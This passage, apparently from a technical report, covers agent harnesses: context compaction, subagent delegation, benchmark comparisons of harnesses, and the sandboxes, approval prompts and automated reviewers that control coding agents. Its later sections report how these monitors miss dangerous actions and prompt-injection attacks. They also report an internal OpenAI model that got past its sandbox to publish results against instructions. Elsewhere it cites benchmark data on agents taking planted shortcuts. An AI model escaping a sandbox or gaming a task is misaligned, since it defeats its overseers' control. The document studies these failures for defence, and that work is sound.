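### What stays in context

A long run eventually fills the context window. Compaction frees space by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. Context editing removes old tool results or old thinking and leaves the rest unchanged.

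Compaction gives the model more control than context editing does. The harness usually triggers the summary, as Codex does when the conversation passes a set length, but a model writes it and so determines what it keeps. The caller can supply instructions for the summary, such as Anthropic's example prompt to preserve every share symbol, the size of every investment and every stated assumption. Context editing follows fixed rules, such as clearing the oldest thinking first, so the model doesn't choose what to remove.

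Compaction can greatly reduce how many tokens the model reads, because the harness sends the whole transcript at every step. In a run of 100 steps with a 1,000-token prompt and 200 new tokens per step, the model reads 1,090,000 tokens in total, by the formula given earlier for AutoGPT-style loops. If the harness instead replaces the transcript with a 1,000-token summary after every 25 steps, the model reads about 435,000 tokens, including what it reads to write the three summaries. The cost falls by less than these figures suggest, because providers charge much less for repeated text and each summary starts a new context that the provider has not yet cached.

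A summary can also omit something the model needs later. In the revenue example, a thought about the month the shop was closed might look unimportant until the database returns a surprisingly low average. Anthropic therefore advises against compacting while a tool call is pending, so Claude can finish that step with its reasoning intact.

The simplest method Anthropic describes replaces the whole history with one summary, followed by the next instruction. It also passes the history check because it leaves no old thinking blocks behind. Anthropic says it trains Claude on long tasks with this method, and that the method works about as well as more elaborate ones for most workloads, but it gives no figures for the comparison. If this is right, training has taught the model to work from its own summaries, which earlier models had to do without such practice.

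A harness that summarizes older messages but keeps recent ones word for word has to remove the thinking blocks from the recent messages. Those blocks were generated after the original messages, so the check rejects them once a summary has replaced those messages. Anthropic's compaction service avoids this problem because its servers summarize the older messages after checking what the caller sent. It can also prepare the summary in the background while the agent keeps working.

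Unlike earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 uses reasoning from all available turns by default. A caller can limit it to reasoning from the current turn if the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant, for example because the user has changed the goal.

### Delegation to subagents

In BabyAGI, a script divided the work among three prompts. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT chose the subtasks and a model for each, but a script determined when it did so. OpenAI's multi-agent feature, released in beta with GPT-5.6, lets the model decide how and when to divide the work. When the caller turns the feature on, the first model, called the root agent, can create subagents that run at the same time. Each subagent has its own context, and the root agent combines their work into the final answer.

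OpenAI's *Multi-agent* lists six actions that agents can take: create a subagent, message an existing one, give it more work, wait for updates, interrupt another agent, or list all the agents and what they are doing. OpenAI's servers carry out these actions, so developers don't have to write code to coordinate the agents.

Suppose a user asks to compare revenue in Germany, France and Japan, and each country has its own reporting system. The root agent could create one subagent per country. The French subagent could create another to work out why two reports disagree. Each subagent would search its own material, and the root agent would see only their findings. All agents use the same model and tools. If a subagent calls one of the developer's own functions, the developer's program still runs it.

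By default, at most three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree, not counting the root agent. The caller can change this number. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents in a run, so capping active subagents does not cap the final cost. The caller can also influence delegation through the prompt, such as by telling the model not to create subagents unless the user asks for them.

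OpenAI advises against the feature when each step depends on the one before, when agents would have to change the same data, or when a developer needs a fixed sequence. The original revenue question is too small to benefit, because creating two subagents for one multiplication and one query would cost more than making the calls directly.

OpenAI says in its guide to building with GPT-5.6 that dividing complex tasks this way leads to faster completion and "higher intelligence". Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to develop a prototype operating system. In another demonstration, 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

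These demonstrations show that a model can keep a very large group of agents working toward one result. Without a comparison to a single agent given the same task and the same number of tokens, we can't tell how much the group helped.

### Training a model to delegate

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work and delegate it to parallel subagents, but doesn't explain how. Such training needs some care if the reward depends only on the outcome. Suppose one rollout investigates the three countries in sequence and another uses three subagents. If both get the right answer, both score 1, so the reward doesn't favor delegation.

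A developer could add a reward for finishing sooner, as MiniMax did when it trained M2 to run independent tool calls in parallel. Like a penalty for tool calls, this reward could teach the model to give up early on hard tasks, or to create subagents that do little, unless only correct answers receive it.

Despite its training, Astra may delegate less often than a developer wants. OpenAI recommends a prompt that tells the model to delegate whenever this could save time or improve quality, and says Astra responds well to such guidance. OpenAI also warns that messages between agents can contain grammar and spacing errors, and suggests asking for legible messages in case a person needs to read them.

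Developers no longer have to run the surrounding harness either. OpenAI's Agents API runs the Codex harness for them, and a single request can specify the task, the model, the tools and the maximum number of active subagents. The multi-agent feature in the Responses API still had to be requested as a beta in a later OpenAI example, which uses the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Asynchronous calls and steering

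Until 2026 a model usually had to wait for its tools. It could make several calls at once, but it didn't run again until the results came back. GPT-6 can continue while a tool is still running, if the caller marks that tool as asynchronous. If the sales database takes a minute to respond, the revenue question might go like this:

1. The model calls `query_sales`, which the caller has marked with `async: true`.
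2. The caller's program starts the query. Meanwhile, the model calls the calculator and gets 7500.
3. The query finishes, and the program returns 5200 with the identifier of the original call.
4. The model matches the result to its earlier call and writes the comparison.

While waiting for a tool's result, the model can now choose to reason, call other tools, or answer a part of the question that doesn't depend on that result. The caller's program still runs the tools and keeps track of unfinished calls.

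Another new feature, mid-turn steering, lets a user send GPT-6 a correction while it is working. For example, the user might decide partway through that a question should cover only online sales. The API keeps the work the model has finished and adds the new instruction before the model continues. The developer needs a WebSocket connection, which stays open in both directions, because with an ordinary web request the program can't send more input until the response is complete.

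Steering is useful when a model delegates work or runs for a long time, because a misunderstanding at the start can otherwise waste hours of work. Astra also asks for clarification more often than earlier models, which tended to make assumptions. OpenAI presents this as an improvement but gives developers several prompts to reduce it, because the model may stop when the user expects it to continue.

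Callers can now also change the effort level partway through a conversation at lower cost. The effort level is part of the text the model reads, so changing it used to prevent the provider from reusing its saved processing of the conversation. Anthropic demonstrates the problem with three requests about a passage from a novel. The first request saved 3,546 tokens, and the second read them back. The third lowered the effort from `medium` to `low`, and the server processed and saved all 3,546 tokens again.

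Both companies now let the caller add the change as a new item at the end of the conversation. A harness can increase thinking before a difficult step and reduce it before a routine one without invalidating the saved text. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that changing the effort level or the available tools no longer breaks the cache with GPT-6. Saved input is 90% cheaper, so losing the cache makes the repeated part of a prompt ten times as expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $0.40 per million tokens for saved input and $8 for other input, a factor of 20.

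Anthropic has replaced other edits to the history in the same way. When something changes, such as the user making the files read-only, a developer can tell Claude in a new system message instead of rewriting the system prompt. A reminder can expire automatically after the next user message. Claude then no longer sees it, but the history check still passes if the developer leaves it in the stored conversation.

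The new controls differ in how firmly they bind the model. The model can fail to follow a system message forbidding changes to files, and effort is only guidance. Removing a tool during the conversation binds the model more firmly. Anthropic's example removes a tool for deleting branches of a software project and adds a message telling Claude that deletion is disabled for the rest of the session.

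## How much the surrounding program still adds to results

If training has moved most decisions into the model, the harness should matter less to an agent's performance. Sang and colleagues state the strongest version of this view. By their definitions, code and prompts shape a pipeline-based agent's actions from outside, while a model-native agent's policy is the model's own.

The claim makes a prediction. Let `S(m, h)` be the share of tasks that model *m* solves in harness *h*. If the agent's policy really were the model's policy, then for any two harnesses that offer suitable tools

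`S(m, h₁) = S(m, h₂)`

and only a change of model would change the score. No agent is likely to pass this test exactly. Experiments can still measure how far apart the two sides are, and whether the gap is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model in the same harness.

### SWE-agent and Agentless

Most of the evidence comes from coding, where a program can check the result. Each SWE-bench task gives the system a project's code and a report of a problem, and the system has to write a patch. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks.

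*SWE-agent* (2024) let the model choose every step but gave it a set of actions specially designed for reading files, editing them and running commands. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), SWE-agent showed that designing these actions carefully made an agent much better at navigating a project and changing the code.

A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose the steps at all. Their script always does the same things:

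1. It shows the model the problem report and a tree of file names, and asks which files look suspicious. A search by similarity of meaning suggests more, and the script keeps three.
2. It shows the model only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and asks which ones matter.
3. It shows the full code of these parts and asks for the exact places to edit. It does this four times.
4. For each of the four answers, it has the model write ten patches, which makes 40.
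5. It has the model write tests that reproduce the problem, and keeps the most common one.
6. It runs the project's existing tests and the new test on the patches, drops those that do worse, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

The table gives results from 2024, which are now of historical interest only. Moatless was another agent with tools for searching code.

| System | Who chose the steps | Model | Solved (SWE-bench Lite) | Cost per problem |
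|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | The model | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | The model | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| SWE-agent | The model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| Moatless | The model | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| Agentless | The script | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |

When both used GPT-4o, the fixed script solved nearly 14 percentage points more of the problems than SWE-agent, at less than a third of the cost. It beat every open-source agent, though the best commercial system, whose developers kept its methods secret, reached 43%. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent can take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and that models of the time were bad at noticing their mistakes, so an early mistake spoiled everything after it.

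Some of the advantage probably came from writing 40 patches and choosing among them, which has little to do with whether the model or the harness chooses the steps. The selection was also rough, because the model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the problem in 213 of the 300 cases, but only 94 of these tests gave the right result when run on the correct fix. Even so, the harness clearly mattered a lot in 2024, and taking decisions away from the model could improve results.

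### A hundred lines of Python

In 2025 the SWE-agent team tried the opposite approach with mini-SWE-agent, which has only about 100 lines of Python for the agent itself. It gives the model only a command line, runs each command and returns the output. It doesn't shorten the history, so an attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window.

SWE-agent's developers explain that in 2024 companies had optimized models for chatting, so getting useful work out of them took a complicated scaffold. By 2025 the companies were training models to write code as agents. With Claude Sonnet 4, the developers' new program solved 65% of the 500 human-checked problems in SWE-bench Verified.

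*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collects SWE-bench Verified scores, in percent, for the same models in different harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with more tools | The model company's own harness | Own harness minus mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 7.8 |
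| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | – | 76.2 | 2.0 |

The gap shrinks with newer models, as the model-native view predicts. But three models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic never published the harness it used for its Sonnet 4 score.

SWE-bench's maintainers now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. Willison points out that this is fair to the models but doesn't measure the quality of the companies' harnesses. Models run in the same minimal loop still vary widely in cost. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both solve 82% of problems, but Opus costs $2.42 a problem and Muse Spark costs $0.35.

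### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

Vals AI has since archived that leaderboard. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) explains that SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure the best models because they solve nearly all of it and because its problems are old enough that a model may have seen the fixes in training.

A model can also look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on the benchmark with web access, and the agent downloaded the project's actual fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off network access.

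Leaked answers would also make harnesses look more alike than they are, because a model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it in any harness.

SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, also had faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, mostly because a hidden test checked for something the instructions never mentioned or because the grading set-up was broken. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. That leaves almost no room for a better harness to improve results, except on a subset of 51 hard tasks where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

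### METR's comparisons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, and readers often suspected that models would do better with commercial ones.

Of METR's two harnesses, ReAct is a plain loop, while Triframe calls the model several times for each step. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare them, and Triframe executes the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is closer to the plain loop, and Claude Code adds subagents. Both have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, and each developer tuned its harness for its own models.

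METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

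The transcripts suggest why the products didn't improve results here. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Developers normally use these programs with a person watching, but nobody is watching in METR's tasks. METR also admits that its adaptations of the two products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex.

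### Swapping the harness and running it again

Some published gaps between harnesses are much larger than METR's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On another leaderboard, a single model's score varied by up to 48 points.

Liu and Han think many such gaps are unreliable. Most come from single runs, yet when Bjarnason and colleagues ran one unchanged set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified, its scores differed by up to 6 points. A poor adapter between harness and benchmark can matter even more. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

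Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. The table shows the percentage of problems solved out of 445 from SWE-bench Verified, or out of 391 of them for Claude Opus 5.5. Cells with two figures show the results of two runs.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
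| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differ by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the most text at each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness.

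Some models still do poorly in particular programs. Qwen3.8-27B scores 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, where many of its responses hit the output length limit and OpenCode doesn't let the model continue them. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems. A developer who tested only one of these models in OpenCode would draw the wrong conclusion about how well the other works there.

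Changing the model affects scores more than changing the harness. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark with problems written from scratch, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports DeepSWE scores ranging from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70% for GPT-5.5.

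A model's tendency to take shortcuts may also persist when its harness changes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take a planted shortcut instead of doing a machine-learning task properly. When two models ran in OpenCode instead of their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

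Harnesses differ far more in token use than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the share of tasks solved varied by up to 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. In a study cited by Liu and Han, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model. Token use nearly doubled, and the score did not improve significantly.

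The equality in Sang and colleagues' definition therefore comes close to holding for many strong models' scores on coding tasks. But Liu and Han compared only harnesses that let the model choose the order of steps. They did not run a fixed script like Agentless with a 2026 model, so we can't tell from their results whether such a script would now help or hurt.

Results differ greatly between harnesses when context is scarce. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can read. One version of the harness supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 problems with the first version and 72 with the second. The second version also helped three other models without further tuning.

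### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest such effect involves one of the strongest models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested people on the games and reports that humans can solve all of them.

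In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `max` | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
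| `high` | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| `medium` | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| `low` | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model can read when it chooses its next move. In the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later as visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compaction to summarize a conversation that grows too long.

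OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

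The Provider Adapter restores Astra's access to its own earlier work without adding any information about the games. This improved scores more than raising the effort setting did. At `low` effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 35 points higher than at `max` effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize tested the two features together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The result also complicates the idea that control always moves toward the model. With the Standard harness, Astra has to choose what to write down, but it did better with the Provider Adapter, which keeps its reasoning automatically.

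The 62.7% is the figure to use for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since all of them play under the same conditions. Those conditions also test whether a model can manage its own notes. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a developer can get from Astra through OpenAI's API. Astra's like-for-like improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol is from an official 7.8% to 62.7%, both in the Standard harness. Comparing the 7.8% with the 99.9% suggests a 92-point improvement, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage.

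### When a model learns inside one harness

OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, the same way it deploys them. Part of Astra's lower score may therefore come from unfamiliar conditions, as in the earlier tests of dropped reasoning. This makes it hard to say how much the harness contributes.

Training by reinforcement learning always takes place in some harness *h*, and the parameters it produces depend on that harness:

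`θ_h = argmax_θ E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from running π_θ inside h`

Suppose a company trained two copies of a model, one in harness A and one in harness B, with these invented results:

| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 70% | 50% |
| Trained in B | 50% | 70% |

Someone who had only the first copy would conclude that harness A is 20 points better. The two harnesses are equally good, averaging 60% each across both copies, and the whole difference comes from whether a copy is used with the harness it was trained with. Companies normally release only one copy, so outsiders can't test the second.

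There is some evidence that models work better in the harness they were trained with. Thangarajah and colleagues, according to Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Commercial models seem less sensitive, at least in coding. On the 45 hardest problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, so any advantage from the matching harness was small.

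A model trained in this way does not fit neatly into either of Sang and colleagues' definitions. It can select its actions without a script and still depend on a particular program to work well.

### Will scaffolds last?

Sang and colleagues expect that once training gives a model an ability it lacked, the harness will stop compensating for the gap and instead provide services around that ability. With tool use, they expect less code that arranges the steps and more that connects models to tools in a standard way. They predict that frameworks such as LangChain will remain important during the transition, until about 2027, after which the remaining work will become standardized infrastructure for things like agents' identities and records of their actions.

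They acknowledge that many practitioners disagree, and quote a saying that working agents are "90% engineering, 10% intelligence". They compare this to the early web, where programmers first wrote every page by hand and later moved much of that work to standard services. That comparison is only suggestive. The move from SWE-agent's designed interface to a bare command line is better evidence for their view, because the same developers built both and found that newer models no longer needed most of the designed interface.

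Framework developers draw the opposite lesson from ARC-AGI-3. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source framework, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official 30.16%, and concludes that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness. The team was measuring its own product. The official score also came from a harness, so the comparison can't show how a model performs without one.

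Smaller advertised gains deserve more suspicion. Liu and Han mention a company that advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code with the same model. They calculate that even a test with 445 problems has only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

The framework developers have the better evidence on context. Managing what the model can read produced large gains in Lewis's experiment and both ARC-AGI-3 comparisons. The evidence for external checks is weaker, because Lewis tested the response to stalled work together with shortening old results. None of the 2026 comparisons found a benefit like the one Agentless had in 2024 from scripts that choose the model's next step, but none tested a comparable script.

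Models are also getting better at working without help from the surrounding program. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness, using only its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, could do very little in that harness. Astra, released in September, made up a compact code in its notes to record where objects were and which moves to make next.

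## Execution, permission and what an operator can see

A model can't run a command itself, even if it manages its own notes or divides its own work. The harness determines whether each call goes ahead, and it may check with a person or a second model first. AutoGPT prompted the user for approval before each command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, combine several kinds of control, partly because they can now run unattended for hours.

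### From tool call to execution

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides Codex's controls into two layers. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. By default, commands can change files only in the current project and can't reach the network. Commands run immediately unless they need more access, which requires approval.

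The operator can open the network to selected sites, and a rule that denies a site overrides any rule that allows it. Codex's web search normally uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones. This lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. In the cloud version of Codex, passwords and other secrets are available only during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

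Claude Code starts most interactive sessions in what it calls auto mode. Anthropic describes the order in which the harness checks a call, apart from some exceptions for sensitive files and commands:

1. It compares the call with the operator's rules, which can allow it, deny it or require the user's approval. A deny rule holds in every mode, even the one that skips approval prompts.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the project without review.
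3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it.

In manual mode, the user decides instead of the classifier. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit can also supply a function that approves or refuses any call the rules don't settle. For the revenue question, the function could approve every query that reads the sales database and refuse every command that changes it.

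| Control | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the model can call | A command line can do the work of many missing tools |
| Sandbox | What a running command can reach | Software flaws, and tasks that need wider access |
| Network rules | Which sites a command can contact | An allowed site can still hold hostile text |
| Approval prompt | Whether one call runs | Users may approve out of habit |
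| Automated reviewer | Whether one call runs | It can misjudge the danger or the user's wishes |
| Step and spending limits | How long a run lasts and what it costs | They ignore what the calls do |

Claude's `max_tokens` limit covers only one response, so a caller who wants to cap a whole run has to add up the responses.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. Many users have written rules that let any Python program run without a prompt, which permits almost anything.

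To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals, and the number of cases in which only one of the two stopped the command, are enough to fill in this table:

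| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers rejected just six of the commands that auto mode missed. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

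The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

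### Automated reviewers

A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so it also matters how often a reviewer blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this rate for an earlier version of the reviewer, a classifier that works in two steps. It first gives a single yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking, and then reasons about the flagged actions before it decides. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first step flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second reduced that to 0.4%, or about 40 actions.

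The extra reasoning also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the quick check missed 6.6%, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

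The classifier in this design receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier can't check where Claude got a detail, such as the number of a job Claude is about to cancel.

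When an agent delegates work, the subagent receives its task as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, then its actions, and finally its report. Programs that call tools are harder to check. According to Anthropic, when Claude writes such a program in Claude Code, the classifier reviews the code once but not the calls inside it.

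Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish its changes. The classifier then blocks actions that would break those limits, but it looks up the instruction in the transcript each time. If compaction removes the message, the limit can be lost, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was available, the original design ended the run, but current versions refuse the action and let Claude continue.

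Codex has a similar reviewer, which OpenAI released in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. In a sample based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

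This reviewer approves 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users do, so an approval rate can't show whether anyone is paying attention. Tests with planted dangers are more informative. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

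Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks turned off, so the result provides almost no evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works. In Codex, full access raised the success rate to 19.03%, which suggests that the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

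### What the operator can read

An operator who approves or investigates an action may want to know why the model proposed it. In ReAct, anyone running the loop could log and edit the reasoning. Developers can still do this with open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

Claude's API has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought, and recent models don't return even a summary by default. A newer option returns short progress notes between tool calls, such as a sentence about which file Claude will edit and why. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable workaround, because several models may refuse.

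Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse, and that omitting the text altogether lets the answer start sooner. Distillation is one kind of misuse that concerns it. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024, it gave partly different reasons, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the model. The argument about monitoring is that a chain of thought is most informative if the model hasn't been trained to make it presentable, but that such text may be unfit to show to users.

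Willison objected at the time that developers need to see how a model handled their prompt, and that hiding this was a step backwards. The policy also makes oversight unequal, because the provider can search the full reasoning for signs of trouble while the company whose files are at risk gets a summary at best.

Operators can still record what the agent does. Codex can export a log of tool results and approval decisions, including whether a person or a setting made each decision. The operator has to turn this on. The log leaves out the text of users' prompts by default, and it doesn't include the reasoning that led to a command.

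### Monitoring a long task

Approving actions one at a time can let through harm that comes from combining them, and better reviewers won't fix this. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the customer list, save files and upload reports. It could combine these actions to put the customer list on a public site.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems of this kind with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a limit of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to post results only on the company's chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model got past the sandbox and published them there.

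OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence suggests that the model is getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI had also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs. Training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour within set limits for longer.

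To test the changes, OpenAI repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI published no rates. The model also didn't always repeat the same misbehaviour, so this was only a rough test.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

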